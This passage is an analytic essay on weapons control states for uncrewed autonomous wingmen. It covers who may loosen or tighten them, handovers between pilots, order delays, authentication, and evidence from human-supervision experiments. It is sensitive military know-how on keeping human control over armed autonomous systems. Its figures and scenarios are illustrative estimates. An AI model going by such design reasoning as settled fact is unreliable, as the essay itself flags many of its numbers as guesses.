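Search reports a test result that raises doubts about relying on boundaries. On its first live flight in one of the new jets, the autonomy software had to hold an altitude and airspeed inside a defined area and work out which way to turn to stay there. It made an inappropriate turn, and Search took over and gave it a safe heading. A simple check that blocks firing outside a boundary should be much easier to build than software that plans a good turn. Still, the software made this error when its whole task was to stay inside the area.

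Search proposes an "agent manual", a single rulebook for supervising all types of autonomous aircraft. It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software, which may differ from how hard they are for a person. It would express the risk as a probability and factor the operator's spare attention into a task's difficulty, so the same task would rate as riskier when the pilot is too busy to give commands.

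That last idea suggests that a wingman's weapons control status should depend partly on how much attention its pilot can give it, but it doesn't settle whether a busier pilot's wingman should have more permission to fire or less. A busy pilot has more need of a wingman that can fire without asking, but is less able to notice that it is about to hit the wrong aircraft. Search, writing for himself and not for the Air Force, expects the software eventually to fly whole missions "except for target selection and weapon employment", which is an argument for staying at hold.

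The closest match in form is a computer game. WarfareSims' *New in v1.07* (2015) describes an update to *Command: Modern Air / Naval Operations*, a detailed war simulation in which computer-run units obey free, tight or hold. The update let players add limits under free and tight:

- how many missiles to fire at each type of target, such as two at a MiG-29 and one at a larger bomber
- how many units may join in
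- the longest range at which a unit may fire automatically, for example 50 nautical miles for a missile that can reach 160
- the range within which a unit may defend itself even if others are already firing at the same target

A unit in the game follows its own settings if it has any and otherwise inherits those of its group, mission or side. The game shows that programmers can implement the three states in software without much trouble, but it is not evidence of safety, because mistaken shots in a game do not kill anyone.

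One of its examples also shows how such rules can go wrong. A player can forbid the use of large antiship missiles against fishing boats and other small craft, but the ban applies only after a unit has positively identified the target as one of these. Until then, the unit follows the settings for "unknown type" and, in the example, fires two missiles. Similarly, at weapons free, a rule that a wingman must never shoot at airliners would protect only the airliners that the software had recognized.

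### Pilots can decline a shot

A pilot at weapons free can choose not to fire on an unknown aircraft cruising in a straight line at 35,000 feet and at an airliner's speed. Software with permission to fire and no other rule will fire whenever the permission applies, so in practice the permission becomes an instruction. The states were written for people who could be trusted to use less than their full permission, and critics can fairly object that an uncrewed wingman can't be trusted to do that.

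One response is to write the pilot's restraint down as rules, similar to the doctrine statements that Aegis crews already use. A wingman's software could check for airways, altitude, speed and neutral labels before the aircraft fires. It would make these checks every time, whereas the captains of the *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg* had wide discretion and still fired on the wrong aircraft.

This answers the objection for dangers that someone has foreseen, but doesn't help much with others. The Patriot officers near Karbala held their fire when they saw fifteen missile tracks at once, without a programmed rule telling them to disbelieve so many. A wingman's software might include a check for implausible numbers of targets, but only if someone had thought of it.

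The objection is therefore strongest against weapons free, where the software would have to make up for the lack of any identification. It is much weaker against weapons tight when a person makes the identification, because that person has already applied some judgment to the aircraft. If the Air Force ever lets wingmen fire without human approval for each shot, it would be safer to start with weapons tight and a person identifying the aircraft.

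### Three settings may be too few

When a pilot tells a human wingman "weapons tight", the wingman already knows roughly how many missiles to use, how far to chase and when to save the last missile for the flight home. Software needs explicit instructions on all of this, and "tight" provides none of them. The game's designers evidently ran into this problem, since they kept the three states and added four more kinds of limit.

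But the states have never carried all this information for crewed aircraft either. The rules of engagement, engagement zones and mission briefing supply the rest. A wingman could likewise load its detailed limits before takeoff, and changing the state would still be a quick way to widen or narrow them. Keeping the states would also help because everyone else in the force already knows them.

More settings would also introduce new errors. If a pilot could choose free, tight or hold separately for fighters, bombers, drones and cruise missiles, one wingman would have 81 possible combinations. Nobody flying a single-seat fighter in combat could keep track of them. Testers would struggle too, because the directive requires additional testing of each new or revised "operating state" after a system's initial operational tests.

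A better design would probably offer the pilot a few packages of settings prepared on the ground. One for escort might put the wingman at hold against aircraft and at tight against missiles, with no more than two shots at any target. Another, for a mass attack, might allow tight against both. Testers could then try each package against friendly jets, airliners and aircraft with broken transponders before anyone had to use it.

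## Who may change the state

Even if planners prepare packages of settings before a flight, someone has to choose between them during the flight. For crewed fighters and missile batteries, the area air defense commander sets the state for the whole joint force and can delegate that power to subordinate commanders.

The joint force commander appoints this officer, usually from the service that contributes the most air defense weapons and can direct them. In a large operation, the area commander may propose splitting the theater into regions, and the regions into sectors, each with its own commander. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow a sector commander to work from a ground control center, a ship or, for a short time, an AWACS (a radar aircraft that directs fighters). U.S. Air Force doctrine allows authority over the state to be delegated further, to the tactical level, within conditions and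 limits that the area commander specifies. The joint definition sets no minimum rank.

According to the U.S. Army, Army officers always keep command of the Army's air defense units, but the area air defense commander controls their fire because it takes place in shared airspace. The same split could suit a wingman, with a flight lead (the pilot in charge of a small group of aircraft) deciding where it flies and a sector commander deciding what it may fire on.

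### Setting the state and ordering the shot

Engagement authority starts with the joint force commander, one level higher than authority over the state, and the commander normally delegates it to the area air defense commander. How far down it goes from there depends on the target. In the joint manual's example, short-range units have authority to engage drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries have authority to engage ballistic missiles, but authority to engage enemy aircraft normally stays at sector level or higher. The U.S. Army's main air defense manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), adds that when an air battle intensifies, engagement authority may pass to the leader of a single Avenger team, which operates a truck-mounted short-range missile launcher.

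Suppose an Avenger team leader may engage drones, and her sector is at weapons tight. She can fire at a drone identified as hostile without asking anyone, but if nobody can identify a drone, she may not fire at it or declare weapons free so that she can. If the sector commander declares weapons free for both aircraft and drones, she still may not fire at a jet, because the decision to engage aircraft remains with him.

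There are good reasons to keep the two powers apart. The team leader may have the best view of one drone and little time to consult anybody. But loosening the state puts every friendly aircraft in the area at more risk, so whoever does it should know roughly where they all are. The Joint Chiefs of Staff cite the risk that a junior command could escalate a conflict by accident as another reason to keep engagement authority at a high level, even when lower units may prepare to fire.

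Anyone who can loosen the weapons control state of a wingman with standing permission to fire has, in effect, engagement authority over everything the new state permits. When a commander moves a missile battery from hold to tight, a person usually still decides on each shot, but the same change to such a wingman also leaves that decision to the aircraft. If the Air Force followed the joint manual's example, the person loosening the state would be a sector commander or higher for enemy aircraft, though the example concerns surface-based defenses and so does not settle the matter for fighters. Engineers could separate engagement authority from control of the state by providing two controls, one for the state and one for whether the wingman may act on it without a further order.

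### Tightening without permission

Subordinates may raise an air defense warning but not lower it. The U.S. Army's *Techniques for Combined Arms for Air Defense* extends this rule to any commander who has the area air defense commander's approval.

Under the Army's definitions, the area commander or a delegated subordinate declares the state. The definitions contain no similar rule allowing subordinates to tighten the state but not loosen it. An area commander could still impose one in the air defense plan, since delegation can come with conditions.

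In practice, crewed units can already tighten the state informally, but not loosen it. A battery commander at weapons free can tell the crew to leave unidentified aircraft alone, at least until higher headquarters orders "engage". Software lacks this discretion, so uncrewed wingmen would need an explicit rule.

The comparison with warnings is also weaker than it looks, because the cautious direction is fairly obvious for a warning but not for a weapons control state. A warning that is too high tires people out and wastes fuel but leaves every weapon usable, while a state that is too tight can let attackers through. In the earlier invented example with 80 hostile aircraft and 20 friendly ones, weapons tight forbade fire on 24 of the attackers.

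Two of the Army's fire control orders offer better models. "Stop fire" halts an engagement because of an unsafe condition inside the firing unit. Anyone in the unit who notices the condition may give the order, and the engagement may continue once someone has corrected the problem. Even the most junior soldiers can therefore stop a shot, although the order doesn't cover doubts about the target.

"Engage hold" stops a Patriot battery in automatic mode from engaging a particular target, but it does not stop missiles already in flight. It also applies to THAAD, a system that intercepts ballistic missiles at higher altitudes. An equivalent for uncrewed wingmen would let a pilot who recognizes a friendly jet protect it without stopping the wingman from engaging other targets. This would remove many of the reasons to tighten the state.

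### Command by negation

The Navy often lets subordinates act without waiting for approval. Its composite warfare doctrine makes officers under a strike group's commander responsible for particular kinds of fighting, such as air and missile defense. Under command by negation, these officers act within the plan and keep their superior informed, and the superior intervenes only to overrule them. This avoids delay, but the superior has to object in time, which did not happen in the *Gettysburg* shootdown.

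A wingman could also work this way, announcing that it will fire at a certain track in ten seconds and then firing unless the pilot objects. If the pilot looked at the wingman's display once a minute, at times unrelated to the announcements, they would see only one announcement in six before the wingman fired. If they could look only once every five minutes, which is how often Search's pilot could spare a command in a fast intercept, they would see one in thirty. An alarm would improve these odds, but it would also interrupt a pilot who may be evading a missile.

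The pilot's silence could mean that the pilot agrees, has not noticed, or is out of contact. Under Directive 3000.09, a wingman like this would probably count as an operator-supervised autonomous weapon.

Command by negation works much better for tightening the state than for loosening it. A flight lead who sees a friendly jet could put the wingman at weapons hold at once and tell the sector commander, who could overrule the change. If the commander misses the message, the friendly jet is still safe from that wingman. The wingman should treat silence as a refusal when the change would loosen the state.

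### Cockpit or command center

*F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the F-22 pilot in the October 2026 demonstration gave high-level tactical directions from the cockpit to a single YFQ-44A. The drone's autonomy software carried them out through maneuvers and simulated combat tasks. Crewed fighters had flown alongside both new types during the summer but had not controlled them. The Air Force is also considering wingmen for the F-16, F-35A, F-15E and F-15EX.

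The demonstration is good evidence that a pilot can direct one wingman in flight. D'Urso does not describe a pilot managing several wingmen or choosing their weapons control status, so the demonstration is weak evidence that the same pilot could do both at once.

U.S. Air Force doctrine is broad enough to allow control from the air or the ground. The Air Force's *Command and Control* describes "Distributed Control" as giving subordinate commanders the authority to direct forces themselves, and those commanders could be in either place.

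CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center*, published before either of the new jets had flown, argues that who directs the wingmen should depend on the mission. Pilots should direct them when the situation changes quickly, and a command center should take over when the force needs to concentrate its effort. In the essay's example, F-35s and their wingmen are hunting enemy fighters when a command center learns that other enemy jets are about to attack a valuable support aircraft hundreds of miles away. It sends the wingmen to protect that aircraft, and the F-35s continue without them at greater risk.

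This is a convincing argument for letting a command center move wingmen, because the F-35 pilots may not know that the distant aircraft is in danger. It does not follow that the center should also choose the wingmen's state, because a pilot flying near an unidentified jet may know more about it than the people who see the whole theater. But wingmen that have flown hundreds of miles may have entered a sector with a different state, and someone has to make sure they apply it.

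### Four possible holders

The flight lead, an air battle manager, the area air defense commander and the mission autonomy software could each control the setting. An air battle manager directs aircraft from a radar plane or a ground center. The comparison of the four below is an estimate based on their roles, not on tests.

| Holder | What they can see | How busy they are | Whether they can reach the wingman | Who answers for a mistake |
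|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lead | Nearby aircraft, plus whatever arrives by data link | Extremely busy in a fight | Usually, because they fly close together | The pilot, and the commander who delegated the power |
| Air battle manager | Most of a sector | Busy with many flights, but has no fighter to fly | Often, though the enemy will try to jam or destroy the radar plane or ground center | The manager, and the sector commander |
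| Area air defense commander | The whole theater, with some delay | Running the entire defense | Only through other people and relays | The area commander |
| Mission autonomy software | What its own sensors and data links provide | Rarely overloaded, if engineers have given it enough computing power | Always | The commander who gave it the power |

The last column follows from the U.S. Army's principle that commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it. This should apply at least as firmly to software, which nobody can discipline, as to a trained lieutenant. A commander who let software choose the state would still have to answer for a wrong shot, perhaps without being able to explain it.

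A flight lead with engagement authority can order single shots from a wingman at hold, so she needs to loosen the state only when there are too many targets to order shots one by one. That is also when she has the least time to check for friendly aircraft. She may well be right to loosen it anyway if missiles are about to hit her, but the case for giving pilots this power rests on that emergency rather than on ordinary combat.

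An air battle manager is probably the best person to loosen the state, within limits set by the sector or area commander. The manager can see whether friendly bombers are returning and can ask other units about an unidentified track. The main weakness of relying on the manager is the danger to the radar plane or control center where the manager works. The area commander is too far from any one wingman to choose its setting minute by minute, but is well placed to set the loosest state allowed in each area.

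The best argument for letting software change the state comes from joint doctrine, which tells planners to establish "conditions for automatic permissions". A commander might order in advance that wingmen go from tight to free if ten or more enemy missiles approach. The commander would have made the decision, and the software would only have to detect the condition. But near Karbala in 2003, the fifteen false missile tracks would have met that condition, and the order would have loosened the state when the radar picture was least reliable.

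It makes more sense to let the software tighten the state, for example when its sensors disagree or it detects a fault. But forty wingmen running the same software could all go to hold at once because of the same fault, whereas people make their mistakes at different times.

These holders can share the job if the wingman always applies the strictest setting that any of them has chosen. Suppose the sector commander allows weapons free, the battle manager has chosen tight and the flight lead has chosen hold. The wingman is then at hold. If the flight lead lifts her restriction, the wingman goes to tight, which the battle manager still requires. The software does not have to work out which order came from the more senior person or arrived last.

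### A handover between two fighters

Suppose the two pilots are under different states. Captain Reyes is flying an F-22 in a northern sector, which is at weapons free because a large raid is arriving. Captain Holt is flying another F-22 in the sector to the south, which is at weapons tight because friendly bombers are returning through it. Reyes controls a wingman that can fire without a further order. He is low on fuel, so he passes control of the wingman to Holt while it is still ten miles north of the boundary. An unidentified aircraft, actually a friendly bomber with a broken transponder, is ten miles south of the boundary.

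It is unclear whether the wingman may fire. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe free and tight as conditions on weapon systems within a defined volume of airspace. Read literally, this definition permits the shot because the wingman is in the northern sector. But Holt now controls the wingman, and her orders are weapons tight. The bomber's crew also expect weapons tight to protect them in the airspace they are flying through.

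The joint manual calls boundaries "areas of risk" and asks commanders to rehearse what happens there. Under the manual, the unit under threat normally has priority of fire when an engagement crosses a boundary. This rule helps decide who should shoot at an enemy, but not which weapons control state protects an unidentified aircraft.

If the wingman keeps its last setting, it stays at weapons free after the handover. Holt assumes that it is at weapons tight, like her own fighter. The wingman shoots down the bomber, although neither pilot has disobeyed an order. To prevent this, the wingman could apply the strictest of four states: those of both pilots, of the airspace it is in and of the airspace its target is in. Here that is weapons tight, so the wingman is not allowed to fire on the bomber.

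The pilots also need to know who is in charge. When commanders temporarily transfer powers such as engagement authority, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the old holder, the new holder and their subordinates all to acknowledge it, and the next headquarters up to confirm the change. The manual's example is a ground control center that passes a sector commander's functions to an AWACS and later takes them back. A wingman could follow the same procedure:

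- Reyes offers the wingman to Holt and remains in charge of it.
- Holt accepts.
- The wingman reports to both pilots who controls it, which state it is applying and which orders it is still carrying out.
- Both sectors record the change.

The list of unfinished orders matters because the pilots' orders may conflict. Suppose Reyes orders the wingman to attack a hostile fighter just before the handover, but Holt wants the wingman to hold. If his order survives, Holt is in charge of an attack she did not choose and may not know about. If it lapses, the fighter may escape. Reyes should finish the attack before he hands over, if he has the fuel. Otherwise the order should lapse unless Holt repeats it.

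If Holt instead passes the wingman to Reyes, the wingman should stay at weapons tight until it is in the northern sector and Reyes confirms weapons free. The northern sector's commander has already declared that state, so Reyes is not loosening it on his own authority. If his confirmation takes 20 seconds, two jets approaching each other at a combined 1,000 knots will be about five and a half nautical miles closer. That delay is reasonable because it prevents a handover from loosening a wingman's state by accident.

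Packages make this harder. If Reyes's package sets hold against aircraft and tight against missiles, and Holt's sets the opposite, the strictest combination is hold against both. The wingman would be nearly useless until the handover ended, so planners would have to keep handovers short or avoid conflicting packages.

### Letting anyone tighten

A simple rule for wingmen would be that anyone in the chain of command may tighten the state, but only named commanders may loosen it. Its advantage is that the first person to notice a mistake can act on it. In the *Gettysburg* shootdown, one person who noticed was the strike group's lawyer. A change to weapons hold might not have stopped the cruiser's captain, but it would stop a wingman that had no self-defense exception. (A lawyer advises the chain of command without being part of it, so the rule would also have to say who counts.)

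However, tightening the state can get people killed. For example, a controller might mistake cruise missiles approaching an air base for friendly aircraft and order the wingmen defending it to weapons hold. If correcting the mistake takes 90 seconds, missiles flying at 500 knots will come 12.5 nautical miles closer in that time.

People will also forget to lift restrictions. If five people can each restrict a wingman, and each wrongly leaves a restriction in place 2% of the time, independently of the others, the wingman will be under at least one unnecessary restriction almost 10% of the time. An enemy could also exploit the rule to disarm the wingmen by forging an order from only one of the five, presumably whoever had the weakest security. Orders to tighten restrictions therefore need authentication too, even though they look harmless.

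The ban on loosening may also make a flight lead hesitate to restrict the wingman, because she would have to call a sector commander to undo her own order. She should be able to lift her own restrictions but no one else's, since lifting her own only returns the wingman to a state that other people have already approved.

With that exception, the rule is sound when most aircraft in the sky are friendly, especially if people can block a single target instead of tightening the whole state. In a mass attack by cruise missiles, unnecessary restrictions do much more harm. An area commander might then reasonably let only the flight lead and the battle manager tighten the state, even though anyone else who notices a friendly aircraft would have to radio one of them.

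## How quickly a change takes effect

Tightening the weapons control status helps a friendly pilot only if the order takes effect before an uncrewed wingman fires. Someone has to notice that the status is wrong, decide to change it and send the order. The aircraft then has to receive and apply it. Missiles already in flight will continue unless someone can stop them.

These delays add up. In a hypothetical case, eight wingmen are patrolling at weapons free when a group of friendly bombers returns early, some with broken transponders. The wingmen should now be at weapons tight.

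| Step | Time | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| A controller notices that some unidentified tracks may be the bombers | 45 seconds | 45 seconds |
| She decides to tighten the state | 15 seconds | 60 seconds |
| She radios the flight lead, who enters the order on a tablet | 25 seconds | 85 seconds |
| The wingmen receive the order and apply it | 5 seconds | 90 seconds |
| A missile launched just before then reaches its target | 30 seconds | 120 seconds |

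Suppose a bomber and a wingman are flying toward each other, each at about the speed of sound, so that the gap between them closes at 600 meters per second. The distance lost is that speed multiplied by the delay:

- 5 seconds, for the wingmen to receive and apply the order, costs 3 kilometers.
- 30 seconds, for the radio call, the tablet and the wingmen together, costs 18 kilometers.
- 120 seconds, for the whole chain, costs 72 kilometers.

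If the controller could send the order straight to the wingmen in 2 seconds, she would save 23 seconds, or about 14 kilometers. She would save more if someone told her at once that the bombers were early. The 45 seconds is a guess, but experiments also suggest that noticing is the slowest step.

### Noticing that something is wrong

After the 2003 shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defense school asked how to make Patriot crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", according to Hawley, whose laboratory had to find an answer.

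According to Hawley, people who monitor an automated system detect abnormal events more slowly than people who run the system by hand. They then need more time to work out what is going on before they can respond usefully. A long run without trouble also makes them skip checks. Hawley considers it unrealistic to expect anyone to stay highly alert for hours while nothing happens, and doubts that training can fully solve the problem, because it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would have to step in.

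He bases this on human-factors research and decades of work with Patriot, so his account is good evidence that automation slows people down. He gives no reaction times, however, so it doesn't show by how much.

A wrong weapons control status may be especially hard to notice because a wingman mistakenly set to weapons free flies its patrol the same way as one correctly set to it until a friendly aircraft comes within range.

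Researchers have compared two ways for one person to supervise several drones. Under "management by consent", the computer acts only if the person approves, while under "management by exception" it acts unless the person vetoes the action in time. Cummings and Mitchell's *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* summarizes two studies by Ruff and colleagues with up to four simulated drones. One found that management by consent produced the best performance and awareness of the situation, and the other found no difference.

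Cummings and Mitchell's own experiment is closer to the problem of changing a wingman's state, because it tested what happens when someone withdraws permission to fire. Twelve people, a mix of students and military personnel, each supervised four simulated drones attacking ground targets. They trained for up to two hours, then did two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 unexpected events and one with 13. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time.

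Each participant used one of four versions of the software, which gave different amounts of help. In three, the operator armed and fired every weapon. In the fourth, the computer did both, and the operator had up to 30 seconds to veto each action. Operators occasionally received a chat message saying that a target was no longer on the list.

Operators destroyed seven wrong targets in the busy sessions and one in the quiet ones. Each busy session offered about three chances to make this mistake and each quiet session about two, so the error rates were roughly 7 in 36 and 1 in 24. The true number of chances was lower because some drones never reached the targets in question. A chat message withdrawing permission to fire therefore failed perhaps a fifth of the time when operators were busy.

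The experiment gives less clear evidence on whether approval is safer than a veto. People with the veto version and people with the most basic version both destroyed more wrong targets than the two groups in between. Cummings and Mitchell suspect that the veto group trusted the computer too much, but the group with the most basic version had little automation to trust. Only three people used each version, and the differences were not statistically significant.

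The version most like management by consent had the worst overall scores in the busy sessions, mainly because it predicted future bottlenecks and operators kept trying to reschedule attacks to avoid them. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the effect of approval itself.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), a longer report on the same experiment, measured how long drones waited when they needed the operator's attention. The operator had not realized that a drone needed anything during 63% of the waiting time in the quiet sessions and 72% in the busy ones. Waiting for the operator to finish with another drone made up only 5% in the quiet sessions and 11% in the busy ones. The rest was time the operator spent on the problem itself.

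The veto version had the least waiting overall because the computer did the arming and firing, but it may also have led to more wrong shots.

*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) applies the same idea to the number of drones one person can handle. Adding waiting time to a model reduced the predicted number by up to 67%, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. Even when operators only had to veto, the number fell by 36%. If the estimate without waiting time were ten drones, a 36% reduction would lower it to about six.

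None of these operators was flying a fighter. A fighter pilot would have far more than two hours of training, but also far more to do. Hayhurst, Covas-Smith and Harris (2025), in *Data-Optimized Human-Machine Teaming With Robotic Wingmen*, warn that the flood of data from wingmen could overload pilots and make them less alert. They argue for this concern but did not measure the effect.

An earlier Navy project put pilots in command of simulated wingmen in air combat. Parry (2017), in *NRL's UAV 'Wingman' Technology Used in Air Combat Trials*, reports that expert pilots felt positive about trusting the software. This suggests that pilots may be willing to use wingmen, but it doesn't show how quickly they would catch a mistake. If Hawley is right, trust could make them slower to catch one.

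Testers could get better numbers by planting errors. The Lieber Institute's *Clarity and Consequence* (2025), an essay by the legal researcher Davit Khachatryan, recommends tests in which the system deliberately misclassifies something to see how the human responds. Testers could do the same with weapons control status by leaving a simulated wingman at weapons free as friendly bombers approach and timing how long the pilot takes to notice.

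### Deciding what to do

Once someone notices the problem, the decision may be quick, particularly if that person is authorized to tighten the weapons control status without asking for permission. The decision takes longer if several wingmen need different things at once.

Cummings and Mitchell describe two ways overloaded operators coped. One operator concentrated on two drones at a time, more or less ignored the others, and missed three targets. Another tried to keep up with all four, left one circling over a target for almost five minutes before he noticed, and missed six.

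Neglecting some of the drones was the better strategy, but it would be dangerous with wingmen that have standing permission to fire. A busy pilot will still neglect some of them. If she can't attend to two of her four wingmen, she should be able to put both at weapons hold with a single command so that they can't fire in the meantime.

### From a spoken order to one that software can read

US forces generally send the weapons control status by voice and tactical chat rather than by tactical data link, according to a 2017 Joint Chiefs of Staff manual. Tactical chat is text messaging between headquarters and units. A tactical data link is a radio network on which computers exchange messages in fixed formats. The air defense plan and its supplementary instructions should specify how the force will send the status.

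Voice and chat work well enough when a person is at the other end. Chat can also be quick. Public Intelligence, a website that publishes government documents, describes troops who used chat to get clearance to fire on a fleeting target instead of spending several minutes calling different agencies. But people read those messages and decided what they meant.

The U.S. Marine Corps publishes a list of short code words for voice and chat, with meanings that all the services have agreed on. This makes it less likely that two pilots will understand the same phrase differently. It does not turn the phrase into a complete order for a computer, which would need to know at least:

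- the state
- the weapons and types of target that it covers
- the area
- the time when it starts and, if there is one, the time when it ends
- who issued it, and a serial number

A pilot who hears "weapons tight" can fill in most of this from the briefing. Software could try to extract it from chat, but people in a hurry write ambiguous messages. For example, the invented message "tight north of the river, except missiles" could mean that wingmen may fire more freely at missiles, that they may not fire at missiles at all, or only that an earlier order about missiles still applies. A pilot can ask, and software probably should too, but every question adds to the delay.

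A fixed message format would avoid this. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 6610.01D* (2010), an instruction on tactical data links, requires systems that use these links to follow common message standards defined in US military standards and NATO agreements. These standards may include a message for weapons control status. The joint manual describes what forces generally do, so it might not mention a message that few units use.

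Outsiders cannot easily find out how quickly a change takes effect. ALSA, an office that produces manuals for several military services at once, has a more detailed publication on air and missile defense, but some of its appendices are on a classified network (ALSA, 2023). ALSA was revising the publication in 2025, so the procedures may be changing.

Even if the standards contain such a message, some aircraft may be unable to receive it. The 2010 instruction allows exceptions to what a system must implement. Fifth-generation fighters such as the F-22 and F-35 also have their own data links. Northrop Grumman's *Understanding Voice+Data Link Networking* covers these links and the gateways that connect different networks. A gateway takes time to translate a message and could lose part of it. If the order is "free against ballistic missiles, tight against aircraft" and the receiving format has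 room for only one state, someone has to decide in advance which state the gateway will send, and it should be the stricter one.

For now, the simplest arrangement is for the pilot to relay the order to the wingman. This needs no new message between headquarters and the aircraft, and the pilot can object if the order makes no sense. But it also makes the pilot a bottleneck. If she can spare the wingman only one command every five minutes, as in Search's fast intercept, an order that arrives at a random moment would wait two and a half minutes on average. At 600 meters per second, that delay amounts to 90 kilometers. A pilot would presumably drop other work for an urgent order to tighten, so the actual delay should be shorter, provided she hears the order.

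The controller could instead send the order directly to the wingmen. That is faster, but the pilot may not realize that her wingmen have stopped shooting. It would be safest to send the order to the aircraft by data link and also announce it by voice. The pilot and the wingmen would still be under different statuses for a few seconds, which does little harm if the change is from free to tight.

### After the order arrives

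A wingman may take a few seconds to go from choosing a target to releasing a missile. If its software checks the state only when it chooses the target, an order not to fire that arrives in between has no effect on that shot. If the sequence takes eight seconds and the order arrives after two, the wingman fires six seconds after receiving the order. Engineers can prevent this by having the software check the state again immediately before release.

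A change is harder to apply to missiles already in flight. If a missile averages 1,000 meters per second and a bomber 40 kilometers away is approaching it at 300 meters per second, they meet after about 31 seconds. During that time, only an order to hold fire can help the bomber's crew, and the wingman needs a way to carry it out.

An AIM-120 can receive updates about its target from the launching aircraft, then switches to its own radar for the last part of its flight. If the wingman stopped sending updates, the missile might well miss, but it might also home in on another aircraft, as a Patriot interceptor apparently did with the Navy F/A-18 in 2003. A command that makes the missile destroy itself, such as Aegis crews have, would be much safer.

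People are also slow to use any chance they have to stop a missile after launch. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for not stopping the missile in flight, because it thought he had enough evidence to do so. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight. Whichever view is right, a wingman's designers should not count on a pilot to abort a missile within 30 seconds.

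These delays also matter legally. Under the laws of war, attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that they should not carry it out. Khachatryan points out that operators can do this only if they can reliably override the machine, and calls for guarantees about how long an override takes, even under jamming.

Engineers could guarantee that a wingman will apply an order within, say, half a second of receiving it, but they cannot guarantee that the order will get through enemy jamming. A promise of "half a second" would therefore be misleading if it left out the time the order takes to reach the aircraft.

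### Getting the order to all eight wingmen

Suppose each of the eight wingmen has a 98% chance of receiving an order, and that these chances are independent. The chance that all eight receive it is

0.98⁸ ≈ 0.85

So an order that almost always reaches any one aircraft fails to reach the whole group about 15% of the time. In nearly all of those cases exactly one wingman misses it, which is awkward because that wingman is still at weapons free while the other seven aircraft behave as everyone expects.

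Repeating the order once helps enormously if the second attempt is independent of the first. A wingman then misses both with a probability of 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004, and the chance that all eight receive at least one is

0.9996⁸ ≈ 0.997

The repeat costs perhaps a second, or 600 meters, so it is a bargain.

Real failures often share a cause. If an enemy jams the frequency for a minute, all eight wingmen miss both the order and the repeat. If every failure were of this kind, all eight would receive the order 98% of the time, but a quick repeat would not help. The sender would do better to use another frequency, a relay aircraft or a different data link, or to ask the pilot to pass the order on.

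### Late to loosen, late to tighten

If an order to loosen the state arrives late, the defenders miss chances to fire at hostile aircraft, whereas a late order to tighten it can lead them to shoot down friendly ones. The invented error rates used earlier give a rough idea of how many aircraft are involved. The defenders fail to identify 22.4 of the hostile aircraft in the sky with 80 hostile aircraft, and 7.2 of the friendly aircraft in the sky with 80 friendly aircraft. Suppose these unidentified aircraft come within range at a steady rate over 20 minutes.

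| Delay | Order to loosen, mostly hostile sky: attackers that wingmen may not yet fire on | Order to tighten, mostly friendly sky: friendly aircraft that wingmen may still fire on |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| 30 seconds | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| 120 seconds | 2.24 | 0.72 |

Missed chances to fire are more common than cases where friendly aircraft are endangered, but defenders can often make up for a missed chance, while nobody can take back a shot at a friendly bomber. If a wingman may not fire at an attacker 60 kilometers away, and the order to loosen its weapons control status comes 30 seconds later, the attacker is still 42 kilometers away and the wingman can fire then. A missile battery further back may also get a chance to fire.

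This reasoning fails close to whatever the wingmen are defending, where there may be no later shot.

At longer range, a wingman should apply an order to tighten weapons control as soon as it has verified the sender, and report back afterwards. For an order to loosen control, it could first repeat the order back and wait for confirmation. If that takes 10 seconds, the range closes by 6 kilometers, which is acceptable at that distance because the check can catch an order sent by mistake.

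Orders can also arrive in the wrong sequence. Suppose a controller sends "free" through a slow relay at 14:00:00, realizes her mistake and sends "tight" directly at 14:00:10. The second order arrives at 14:00:11 and the first at 14:00:15. A wingman that obeys whichever order arrived last switches to weapons free, even though the controller's later order was "tight". Automatic repeats make this more likely because old orders keep arriving. The serial number prevents this by letting the wingman ignore any order older than the latest one it has from the same sender.

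### Acknowledgment, authentication and display

The wingman should reply to an order by reporting the weapons control status it is now applying, so that the controller knows whether her order worked. Confirming receipt is not enough, because the wingman may have received an order that it cannot apply, or a gateway may have changed the order on the way. If the controller sent "tight" and the wingman reports "free", she knows at once that her order is not in effect.

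Replies can get lost too. If each reply also has an independent 98% chance of arriving, all eight wingmen receive the order about 85% of the time, but the controller hears back from all eight only about 72% of the time. In about 13% of cases, then, every wingman is in the correct state but at least one reply is missing. She should treat any wingman that hasn't replied as if it had missed the order to tighten, send the order again and, if possible, warn friendly aircraft to keep away from that wingman.

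Wingmen also have to check that an order is genuine. The code words offer no protection because, according to the U.S. Marine Corps, brevity codes are meant to shorten messages, not conceal them. On the radio, a pilot may recognize the controller's voice or ask for a password. An uncrewed aircraft needs a cryptographic signature, which its computer can check in a fraction of a second. The signature should cover the order's time and serial number. Otherwise an enemy could record a genuine "weapons free" and rebroadcast it later.

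Hayhurst and colleagues recommend encryption that can withstand quantum computers, partly because an enemy could store intercepted data and decrypt it years later. This danger is minor for weapons control status, because a long-expired order is of little use to anyone. It would be far worse if an enemy forged a new order during the battle.

Authentication can also block genuine orders. If a ground crew loads the wrong key, the wingman will reject all of them, including an order to tighten its weapons control status. This mistake is plausible, since a missing identification code contributed to the Tornado shootdown in 2003. Crews should send each wingman a test order before takeoff and check that it obeys. If a wingman rejects an order in flight, it should alert its pilot.

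The pilot needs to see at a glance what state each wingman last reported, how old that report is, and whether an order is still on its way. A pilot who taps "tight" and then sees "tight" on the display will naturally assume that the wingman is at weapons tight, when the tablet may only have sent the order. "Tight sent, free 8 seconds ago" is clumsier, but it correctly distinguishes the order from the last reported state.

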